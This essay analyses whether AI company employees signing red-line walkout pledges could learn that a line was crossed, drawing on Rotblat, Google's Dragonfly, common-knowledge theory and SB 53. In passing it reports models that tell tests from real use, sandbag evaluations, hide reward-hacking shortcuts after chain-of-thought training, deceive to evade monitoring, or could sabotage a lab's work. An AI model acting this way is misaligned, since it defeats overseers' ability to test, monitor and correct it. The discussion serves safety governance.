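# Can AI lab employees tell when a pledge's red line has been crossed?

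## What an employee red-line pledge requires its signatories to know

In a red-line pledge, employees of an AI company promise together that if their employer does a stated thing, they will respond with a stated action, usually stopping work. AI employees already sign public appeals in large numbers. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if needed. Unlike such a letter, a pledge commits its signatories to act themselves, but only once their employer has crossed the red line, so they need a way to find out whether it has.

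The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem alone. He came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in January 1944 only because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he intended to leave if that reason no longer held. For most of the year he suspected that it didn't. He could see how much money and manpower the Americans were using, and he doubted that Germany could match it in the middle of a war. But he stayed, and Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.

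The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, a transcript from 1989, describes how the doubt ended. James Chadwick, a close friend of Rotblat's, had moved to Washington to head the British Mission, where he saw intelligence that the scientists did not. On a visit to Los Alamos in October 1944, he told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat then decided to leave. His interviewer, Martin Sherwin, a historian who had written a book on the project, was surprised that anyone there knew so early, but Rotblat was sure of the date. Rotblat was recalling events from 45 years earlier, but his account fits a 1994 review by the Federation of American Scientists, which says the British were convinced by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, and the Americans by the summer of 1944. The British had therefore been convinced for more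 than a year before a scientist who was ready to act on the information heard it from a friend.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story, that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Many scientists might have stayed at Los Alamos despite the news. When Rotblat asked colleagues, at the time and long afterward, why they had stayed, they most often cited scientific curiosity, and some hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. He thought the majority had no moral scruples about the work. But he also describes scientists of the kind a pledge is meant for, who agreed that the project should have stopped once the German threat was gone but would not take a stand individually because they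 feared for their careers.

### The parts of a conditional pledge

A conditional pledge has four parts: the red line, the trigger, the number of signatories needed, and the action they promise. The red line is the conduct or state of affairs at a lab that the signatories say they will not accept. The trigger is the event, as worded in the pledge, that obliges them to act. It may be the red line itself or only a sign of it.

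*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk, proposes a conditional pledge. Each signatory agrees to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab sign. Signatories could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or keep coming to work but work only on safety. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests seven labs, two of them Chinese. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work. A website would keep the names secret until the condition was met. Until then, it would post a running count for each lab, with the labs' names disguised.

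This design has no red line. Its signatories object to the race as a whole, and they agree to walk out once the number of signatures at each lab passes N. Nobody has to discover anything about what goes on inside a lab, because every signatory can see the counts on the same page and reasonably assume that the others are looking too. The author admits to unsolved problems, chiefly how to check that a signatory works at a lab without alerting the employer, and sees no risk-free way to authenticate a work e-mail address. These problems are serious, since a padded count would set off a walkout without the support it appeared to have.

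When a pledge's red line depends on a lab's conduct, signatories may not be able to tell whether it has been crossed. Suppose the employees of one lab promise to stop capability work for three months if the lab trains a stronger model after its own tests have shown that the current one can help a novice build a biological weapon, and before the safeguards it promised are working. The test result, the state of the safeguards and the decision to train are all private facts, meaning that only some people inside the lab know them. Labs also practise compartmentalization, which limits information to the people cleared for a given project, so a signatory who sits two desks away from someone on the project may know none of the three.

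The drafters could instead pick a trigger that anyone can confirm without inside access. For example, signatories might pledge to stop work if the lab releases a model without publishing a safety report. But the lab can cross the red line without setting off this trigger, or set it off without crossing the red line. If the lab trains the dangerous model and never releases it, the result is a missed trigger, and signatories keep working on what they pledged to refuse. If the lab ships a harmless update and publishes the report a week late, the result is a false trigger, and signatories can lose their jobs for no reason. The pledge probably won't survive a false trigger either, because people who have walked out by mistake once will be slow to do it again.

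### Three separate requirements

For a pledge about conduct to produce a walkout, the lab must have crossed the line, signatories must learn that it has, and each must know that enough of the others have learned it too. Rotblat's case shows that one of these conditions can be met without the others. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Germany had by the summer of 1942 made the decisions that ruled out a bomb. Rotblat learned of this in October 1944, and he was in no position to find out how many of his colleagues also knew.

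A pledge to walk out only if the lab crosses a red line requires signatories to know that the line has been crossed, even though its text mentions only the crossing. This follows from a result in Moses (2016), *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, which proves for a wide class of systems that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, knowing that fact is also a necessary condition. Someone who acts without knowing that the condition holds would also act in a possible situation that looks exactly the same to them but in which the condition fails, and so would break the rule. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that must pay only customers in credit. If it loses its connection to the bank, it must refuse even a customer with plenty of money, because it cannot check whether that customer is in credit. Likewise, a signatory who cannot tell whether the lab has crossed the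 line must keep working to honor the pledge.

Signatories need to know about one another because joining a walkout is risky and a walkout of three people achieves little. The economist Michael Chwe studied this situation as a "revolt game", in which each person will join only a revolt of at least a certain size. Someone who wants at least three participants has to know of two others. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2020) analyzes a version that allows for doubt. A person in this version gets a payoff of 1 − p for joining a revolt that turns out big enough, p for staying at home when it turns out too small, and 0 for guessing wrong. If she thinks the probability of a big enough revolt is q, her expected payoff is q(1 − p) from joining and (1 − q)p from staying at home, so joining is better exactly when q is greater than p. The value p is therefore the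 confidence she needs before she joins, and it may be high for an employee whose visa depends on the job.

A signatory's confidence depends on what she thinks the others will do, which depends on what they think she will do, and so on. Suppose that 100 signatories each get a separate private message saying that the lab has crossed the line. All of them know, but none knows that anyone else does. A second round of messages saying that everyone received the first adds one layer, but now each signatory may wonder who got the second. The regress would end with common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on without limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the concept in 1969. Anything less than common knowledge is not quite enough for safe coordination.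 *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) extends the argument to any finite number of layers, and Moses proves that people who must act at the same moment need common knowledge of whatever their action depends on.

Taken strictly, this requirement would rule out almost any joint action. *Common knowledge revisited* describes the paradox that coordination requires common knowledge, which nobody can attain in practical settings. Yet people do coordinate, so it must be possible to relax the requirement.

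One way is to require probable belief instead of knowledge. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that if "everyone knows" is replaced with "everyone believes with probability at least p" at every layer, people behave approximately as they would under common knowledge. Burrell and Schoenebeck relax the condition further by requiring it of only a fraction of the group. If a pledge has 100 signatories and needs 50, the other 50 can know nothing.

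Signatories also don't all have to act at the same time. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, describes people joining in stages, initial adopters first and then followers. People in each stage need to know about the earlier stages, but they need common knowledge only within their own. Rotblat was an initial adopter, willing to act alone. If he had been free to give his reason, the colleagues who shared it would at least have had someone to follow.

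A public event gives signatories most of this knowledge at once, because it leads people to believe both that it happened and that others saw it. People seem to reason this way without being taught to. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reports two studies in which participants inferred that public events justified mutual understanding to any depth. Participants sometimes stretched the inference too far or confused one state of knowledge with another, so signatories could still misjudge what the others know after a public trigger.

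### What a person can see and what a person can prove

An employee who has seen the line crossed may still be unable to prove it to anyone else. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, distinguishes facts that the parties to a contract can observe from facts that a court can verify. In his example, a coal mine supplies a power plant next door. Both managers may know what it costs to dig the coal, but the contract cannot tie the price to that cost if a court cannot check it.

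The usual remedy is to base the contract on something a court can check. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes how companies tie a manager's pay to profits or the share price, although luck affects both. Venture capital contracts even contain triggers. In start-up deals studied by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, whom Hart cites, an investor might gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. The investor cares about whether the company is being run well, which neither figure measures exactly, but both can be checked without relying on the founder's word.

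The other signatories to a pledge have to decide, as a court would, whether to believe a report that a red line has been crossed. An engineer may have watched a safety test fail, but a colleague on another team has only her account. Rotblat never saw the intelligence himself. He trusted Chadwick's word because he knew Chadwick, but anyone Rotblat told would have had the story third-hand. Trust that depends on knowing someone is hard to pass on to others. In 1943 Michael Perrin, the chief scientific adviser on nuclear matters to British intelligence, told General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, that there would be no German bomb. Groves replied that he did not believe it, although Perrin was well placed to know.

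Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole designed a procedure that can, in theory, draw out the truth when both parties know it and the court does not. In Hart's example, the mine's manager announces her cost, and the power plant may challenge the figure. If it does, she pays a large fine and is offered a price for her coal between the cost she announced and the cost the plant claims. She would lose money by accepting if her announcement had been honest, so accepting exposes a lie, and the plant then receives her fine. If she declines, the challenge has failed, and the plant must pay a fine equal to the one she paid. Hart knows of no contract that uses such a procedure. He also notes the objection that these procedures can fail after small departures from common knowledge, and the signatories of a pledge have little common knowledge to begin with.

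### A hundred signatories

Suppose that 100 employees have signed, the walkout needs 50 of them, and the lab has secretly crossed the line. If each signatory independently has a 30% chance of learning this, 30 will know on average. The chance that at least 50 will know is the sum of C(100, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(100 − k) for k from 50 to 100, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 100. That sum is about 0.000022, or 1 in 45,000.

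A signatory who knows the line has been crossed can do the same calculation. She needs 49 of the other 99 to know too, and the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. Even in the unlikely case that 50 people did know, each would have good reason to think the others did not, and would not act. If all 100 saw a public event at the same time, each could see that the rest knew. Raising the number needed to 90 would then not change what they have to find out.

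The private figure depends heavily on how likely each signatory is to hear. It rises to 2.7% if each has a 40% chance, and to 54% if each has a 50% chance. It depends even more on the assumption that signatories hear independently, which is not very realistic because people who share a project or a lunch table tend to hear things together. In the first four rows below, every signatory has the same 30% chance of knowing (in the fourth, because the lab picks its 30 people at random), and only the pattern of who knows differs.

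| How the fact spreads | Average number who know | Chance that at least 50 know |
|---|---|---|
| Each signatory learns independently | 30 | 0.002% |
| Ten teams of ten; each team learns as a unit | 30 | 15% |
| Either everyone learns or no one does | 30 | 30% |
| The lab tells exactly 30 people | 30 | 0% |
| A public event that all see | 100 | 100% |

Clumping therefore helps if the clumps can add up to 50. It also lets an informed person infer more about who else knows. A member of an informed team of ten knows that her nine colleagues know, so she needs at least four of the other nine teams to have heard as well. The chance of that is 27%, so she would join only if she were willing to walk out at those odds. If she knows that the lab has told exactly 30 people, including her, she can be certain that the walkout will fall short unless somebody talks.

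## What employees can and cannot see inside a lab

In 2018 Google was secretly developing a search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would block results about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. The Intercept (2018) reported that August that Google had briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees on the project, or about 0.35%. Suppose that 100 randomly chosen Google employees had pledged to stop work if the company built such a search engine. There would have been about a 70% chance that none of them knew about Dragonfly.

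### How Google kept Dragonfly secret

Google executives began discussing the Dragonfly search engine in 2016 and brought in engineers in early 2017. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes the secrecy around it, based on interviews with four people who worked on the project. Only one, the senior engineer Yonatan Zunger, gave his name, and Google declined to answer questions. According to these sources, leaders often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings. Managers warned some staff that they could lose their jobs for mentioning it to colleagues outside the project. Even people on the project had trouble sharing what they knew, because management discouraged the project's teams from talking to each other except through the staff of Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China.

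Google's privacy, security and legal teams normally review every new product. Zunger had the job of writing Dragonfly's privacy review, and he planned to present it to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google kept postponing the meeting. When it took place in June 2017, nobody told Zunger, so he missed it. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, later told employees that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it. Staff on the project had orders not to discuss it with him.

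Zunger called this highly unusual. Even on very confidential work, he said, people at Google normally talked openly within a project and with senior leadership. Dragonfly was therefore not typical, but it may show how leaders handle a project they expect their staff to oppose. One employee said the leaders' biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow them down. A pledge would give a lab's leaders the same fear, and so a reason to let only a small group know about conduct that would cross its red line.

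Dragonfly stayed secret for more than 18 months. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* reports that most employees then learned of it from the press. About 1,400 of them signed a protest letter, which Gizmodo published. They wrote that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work, and that "Google employees need to know what we're building." Two organizers wrote in an email to colleagues that relying on individual employees to protest "assumes employees know about a project to begin with."

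Engineers on Dragonfly, Google's censored search project for China, collected the searches that people in China typed into 265.com, a Chinese website Google owned, and used them to work out which results to censor. Company procedure required the privacy team to review any such use of search data, but even that team learned of it from the press. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that the privacy team then confronted the executives in charge, the engineers lost access to the data, and work on Dragonfly effectively stopped. The project had between six and eight privacy and security staff the year before. A small, well-placed group could have a large effect once it had the information, but it got the information only because somebody leaked it.

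### Six kinds of fact

Dragonfly began with a decision by a few executives. A red line at an AI lab might also concern a training decision, a test result, the state of a safeguard, or how a model is used inside the lab or by a customer. The table shows what employees can probably see in each case, though labs differ.

| Fact | Who probably learns first | What other staff may notice | Could the lab itself not know? |
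|---|---|---|---|
| Training decision | The leaders who allocate computing power and the engineers who set up the run | Busy chips, code changes, colleagues moving to a new project | Yes, if the training departs from the plan by mistake |
| Evaluation result | The testing team | A late launch or a draft safety report | Yes, if the test fails to show what the model can do |
| State of a safeguard | The engineers who maintain it | A fault report, if anyone files one | Yes, if nobody has found the gap |
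| Internal deployment | The team that trained the model | A new model in the company's tools, unless one team keeps it | Seldom, though it may not know everything the model does |
| Customer's use | Sales staff and those who monitor misuse; cleared staff if the work is classified | Perhaps a contract announcement | Yes, if the model runs on the customer's own systems |
| Leadership decision | The people who make it | New deadlines, budgets and assignments | No |

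A lab can't easily hide a large training run from its employees completely, because the run uses chips that other teams want. It can more easily hide what it is training and how. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a September 2026 report by The Information that OpenAI's new Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. A design choice like this one might determine whether a lab has broken a pledge against models whose reasoning people can't read. An engineer on the model team would know about the choice from the start, while someone who works on billing might learn about it from the news.

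Employees who test a model can be certain of its score and still be wrong about what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A lab could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release. If the pledge's red line is "the model can help a novice build a weapon", it's possible that nobody at the lab knows whether it has been crossed. If the red line is "the lab's own tests show that the model can", the testing team knows, but a model that underperforms on the tests will never cross it.

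A broken safeguard often looks like a working one until something gets past it. Staff outside the responsible team may hear about a lapse only when the company reports it. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. A signatory on another team could therefore learn of a lapse months after it began, and possibly after it ended.

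Internal deployment is probably the easiest of the six for ordinary staff to see, because they are often the users. But a lab can restrict a new model to one team, and staff who know a model is running may not know what it is doing. In a policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic set a goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development work and AI systems that search those logs for problems. The company presumably did not have this fully in place at the time.

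When customers use a model through the lab's own servers, the lab can, at least in principle, inspect what they ask it to do. But a military customer may run the model on a classified network. Lab staff without security clearance could then see nothing, and the lab itself might receive no record of individual uses. A pledge signatory would have to rely on whoever oversees the contract. Anthropic's Risk Reports might not help her either, because the company can redact even the staff versions for reasons that include national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.

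Secrecy about military work had already led Google employees to protest earlier in 2018. They objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that could identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. According to BuzzFeed News, they too were responding to leaked information. Google let the contract expire.

A leadership decision may leave no record if nobody takes notes, and its effects can mislead even people close to it. In October 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described Dragonfly as an experiment that the company might never launch. This confused the staff building it, because managers had told them to have it ready between January and April 2019, or sooner. They knew the software and the schedule but could not tell what Pichai intended.

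### Training errors that nobody noticed

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or worse behavior. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Training on written reasoning would therefore be a sensible red line for a pledge, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all done it by accident.

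*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning in one training run. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of shortcut-related words fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

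This was a small run that Google did not use for any production model. Google measured the damage by going back to a run it had already done. Nobody had decided to penalize the reasoning, so an employee who sat in on every decision would have had nothing to report. Someone who read the reasoning during the run would have seen less and less talk of shortcuts, and might well have taken that as a good sign.

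OpenAI's mistake did reach its products. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI found it. The company built a system to detect training on written reasoning, ran it over past training runs, and found that some of the AI graders that had scored recent models during training could read the models' reasoning. For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored about 1.5% of the attempts. The reviewer, whose organization had seen a draft of OpenAI's findings, mostly agreed with OpenAI that the effect was probably small.

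Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error caused Anthropic to train against the model's chain of thought (CoT) in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had gone unnoticed in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The report speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It says that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the error.

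The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, and its authors had heard that people there were working hard to do so. OpenAI's disclosure came afterward. Well-connected outsiders had believed that OpenAI had not crossed this line when it already had, and the people at OpenAI who were trying to prevent that may have believed the same.

Signatories can't learn a fact by sharing information if none of them knows it. The drafters of a pledge could instead tie the trigger to what the lab does after it discovers an error, such as releasing a model without disclosing that it trained on the model's reasoning. This would also spare signatories from having to walk out over an honest mistake.

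### Thresholds that a few people judge

Anthropic's policy says its threshold for AI that automates AI research is met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that is probably related to automation. The benchmark is double the usual rate, or two years of progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, a year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

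An employee can see much of the evidence, including rising test scores and how much of her own team's code the models write. But the threshold depends on how progress compares with the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, which someone has to estimate. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, as opposed to new staff or more chips. Two engineers could therefore study the same charts and disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold.

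The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so even an employee who has all the data cannot tell from it what they concluded.

Anthropic promises to tell its staff more than Google did in 2018. In each Risk Report, it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, and all staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

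But the 30 days begin only when the company makes that determination. The regular reports also cover an internal model only after Anthropic has made such a determination about it. The exception is any model Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which is covered automatically. So if the leadership delays a difficult judgment, most staff will also hear about it later.

The drafters of a pledge could write "if Anthropic determines that it has crossed the threshold", which is fairly clear but makes the trigger depend on the leaders whose conduct the pledge is supposed to check. If they wrote "if Anthropic crosses the threshold" instead, each signatory would have to judge for herself whether that had happened and guess how the others had judged it.

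### Tents and chat channels

OpenAI compartmentalizes its work through "information tenting", which allows only employees whom the company has "read into" a project to access its information. The restriction covers code, data and even conversations between teams. The Financial Times described the practice in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the report.

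OpenAI used tenting for o1, the reasoning model it developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only staff with clearance for o1 could discuss it in shared office space. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said OpenAI later began to tell more people the particular things they needed to know.

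Telling employees either everything or nothing is stricter than sharing single pieces of information, and it is worse for a pledge. It lets the company decide almost exactly how many signatories know, as in the earlier example of a lab that tells 30 people. If the company shares single pieces, more people know something, although perhaps nobody outside the core group knows enough to tell that a line has been crossed.

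Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, worked at the company from May 2024 to June 2025 and described it in a blog post that July. OpenAI ran almost entirely on Slack, a workplace chat program, with separate workspaces and layers of permissions, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. French-Owen regularly saw press stories about things that OpenAI had not yet announced to its own staff. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* adds that the company closely guarded its revenue and spending figures. French-Owen had not left in anger, which makes him more believable, but he also wrote that there was no single OpenAI experience.

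Much of what he describes is the ordinary disorder of a fast-growing company, which will lose track of information unless it works hard not to. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his year there, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, he heard that there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex were in circulation before the company decided to launch one. An employee could easily have missed one of these prototypes even if nobody hid it.

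Signatories can deal with ordinary disorder much more easily than with secrecy. Disorder leaves knowledge scattered around the company, so a large group of signatories will probably include someone who knows, and asking around may find that person. Signatories could even agree that one member of each team will monitor a particular safeguard. Asking doesn't help much when leaders are keeping a secret. Google employees who questioned their managers about Dragonfly after the leak learned only that the managers could not share details. In a company that is watching for leaks, asking may also attract attention, whatever the employee's confidentiality agreement allows her to say.

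A signatory outside the lab's leadership who has heard nothing about a failed test can't infer much from the silence. The model may have passed, the news may not have reached her team, or someone may have ordered the testers not to talk.

### The security case for restriction

Labs also have good reasons to keep information from their own employees. According to McKay, OpenAI began tightening its security in the summer of 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, cheap model in January 2025. OpenAI believes that DeepSeek used distillation, which means training a model to imitate another's outputs. Distillation is a fairly weak argument for tenting, because a rival can collect a model's outputs as a customer, regardless of what the lab's engineers tell each other.

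Insider theft is a better argument for restricting what employees can see. The US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. Employees can hand over only what they can access, and a thief can use a stolen model almost immediately.

Anthropic gives further reasons for compartmentalization in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. AI systems inside a lab might one day sabotage its work, for instance by manipulating how the lab trains their successors or the evidence it uses to judge their safety. Compartmentalization and code review would limit the damage any one system could do.

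The policy recommends that labs adopt strong internal compartmentalization, controls or monitoring once AI can automate research. These measures should prevent any insider, including the chief executive, from using the company's less restricted internal tools to cause a catastrophe. Signatories might well want such controls, since a leader who secretly misuses a model would cross most people's red lines.

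Most of these measures limit what people and AI systems can do, and don't require keeping staff ignorant of how the company is behaving. An employee can learn that a model failed a safety test without having a copy of the model or the power to change its training code. Anthropic evidently thinks such security measures are compatible with keeping staff informed, since the policy that recommends compartmentalization also promises unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 people.

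Sometimes, though, the safety information is itself secret. The details of a biological weapons test, for example, could help someone build a weapon. Commercial secrets can also matter to safety. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's accidental training on written reasoning, the reviewer thought the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post was how much reinforcement learning (training by reward) the company had done. OpenAI had left the figure out because it was commercially sensitive, but without it outsiders could not easily judge whether a small error had been repeated often enough to do harm.

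### What inside access is worth

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimates how much more an employee knows than a well-informed outsider. He thinks the private information he would get from a job at a leading AI company would be as useful to him, for making AI go well, as knowing today everything he will know about 2.5 months from now.

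The number is Shlegeris's judgment, which he reached by considering three areas. He thinks insiders have their most important advantage in safety work, because they know how their company trains models to behave, what goes wrong and how colleagues react. He ranks early knowledge of what new models can do second, and expects it to be worth less now that companies release models soon after finishing them. He ranks technical advances last. The company employees he asked gave a similar median answer, but he did not conduct a proper survey and would like someone to do one. He is not very sure of his conclusion.

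Shlegeris is an outsider, but he talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time and hears plenty of gossip, so an ordinary member of the public would presumably gain more than 2.5 months from the same job.

Shlegeris also guesses that technical employees know more than half of what their company's chief executive knows and an outsider like him doesn't. Compartmentalization keeps them from knowing all of it. They also learn little about other companies except through rumor, which matters if a pledge covers several labs.

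Shlegeris's "more than half" covers everything that an employee learns, so it does not mean that a signatory has a better than even chance of knowing when her lab crosses a red line. Most of what employees learn, such as how the company trains a model's character, is knowledge that large teams need for their work. A red line concerns one particular fact, which the company may be trying much harder to protect. A Google engineer in 2017 could have known far more about the company than any outsider and still never have heard of Dragonfly.

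Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink for a while, as competition pushes companies to release their models quickly, but it could then grow a great deal. If one company's AI systems speed up its research so much that it takes a clear lead, it will be under less pressure to release anything and may keep its best models for internal use. He thinks that gossip might stop then. A two-month delay would also matter more, because more would happen in that time, and the company might make irreversible decisions before anyone outside could comment. Regulation or pressure from employees could counter this, but on balance he expects the leading company to become more opaque.

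His forecast is mainly about what outsiders will know, but the same change could also leave most employees uninformed. A company that relies on AI systems for its research needs fewer people for a training run, and it can give the newest model to a small group while everyone else uses an older one. A pledge signed by hundreds of employees might then depend on what a few dozen of them can see.

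## What an employee who knows may say, and to whom

Suppose one of those few dozen people is a tester at a lab in California who has signed the pledge on biological weapons from the earlier example. She ran the test that showed the current model can help a novice build such a weapon. The engineers have told her that the promised safeguards are late, and this week the lab started training a stronger model anyway. As far as she can tell, none of the pledge's 99 other signatories knows this.

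An employee who knows that a red line has been crossed can't freely tell people outside the lab. She has signed an agreement to keep the lab's information confidential, and the lab can also sue her under trade-secret law if she reveals something commercially valuable. Whistleblower law makes exceptions, but only for disclosing certain facts to certain recipients.

### What SB 53 allows her to report

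California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mainly requires AI companies to publish safety information and report incidents, but it also added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. Under the central whistleblower provision, section 1107.1 (reproduced on FindLaw), a "frontier developer" may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures, or punish one who does.

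A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, identifies only two companies publicly known to have done so by January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Others have probably passed that threshold since. But labs don't always publish how much computing power they use, so an employee may not be sure whether SB 53 applies to her employer.

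A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The tester almost certainly qualifies, but it is much less clear who else does. According to LawAI, a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. Contractors get no protection, although labs often hire them to test models.

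The tester needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either that the company has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can meet this standard even if she turns out to be wrong. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

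Employees outside the covered group can still rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations of any law. SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful by placing new legal requirements on AI companies. For instance, a large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, now violates state law if it does not follow its own published safety framework, and section 1102.5 protects an engineer with no safety duties who reports a suspected violation.

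What a signatory may report therefore depends on which red line the lab has crossed. The table applies the two laws to some possible red lines at a large developer.

| What the lab has done | Who may report it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored its published safety framework | Any employee | It violates SB 53 |
| Continued without safeguards after a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon | Covered employees | It may pose a catastrophic risk |
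| Hidden from the state that a model deceived it to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that raised catastrophic risk | Any employee | SB 53 requires a report |
| Trained a model on its written reasoning | Probably nobody, unless the lab misled the public about it | No rule in SB 53 forbids it |
| Supplied a model for a lawful military operation | Probably nobody | SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity |

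A pledge's drafters could therefore give signatories more legal protection by tying the red line to a promise in the lab's safety framework. But the lab can change the framework, as long as it publishes a justification for any material change. This protection is also unavailable for red lines against conduct that no lab has promised to avoid, such as some kinds of military work.

### Her manager and the internal hotline

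The tester is safest telling her manager, because section 1107.1 protects disclosures to anyone with authority over her. A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously through an internal process, which requires only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone could use this process properly, lose her anonymity, and then have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished her, because her belief was sincere but fell short of reasonable cause.

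Even if she reports anonymously, the company may be able to identify her. If only three people ran the test, it can easily narrow the source of a report about it to those three, and nothing in SB 53 expressly forbids the company from trying to identify the source.

If the company fires her and she shows that her report probably contributed to the decision, section 1107.1 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider whether the firing would frighten other covered employees. The state's penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, so the threat of her lawsuit probably matters more.

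Retaliation is still hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave another reason for firing her and said her objections played no part. She disputes that reason, and her colleagues had no way to tell who was right.

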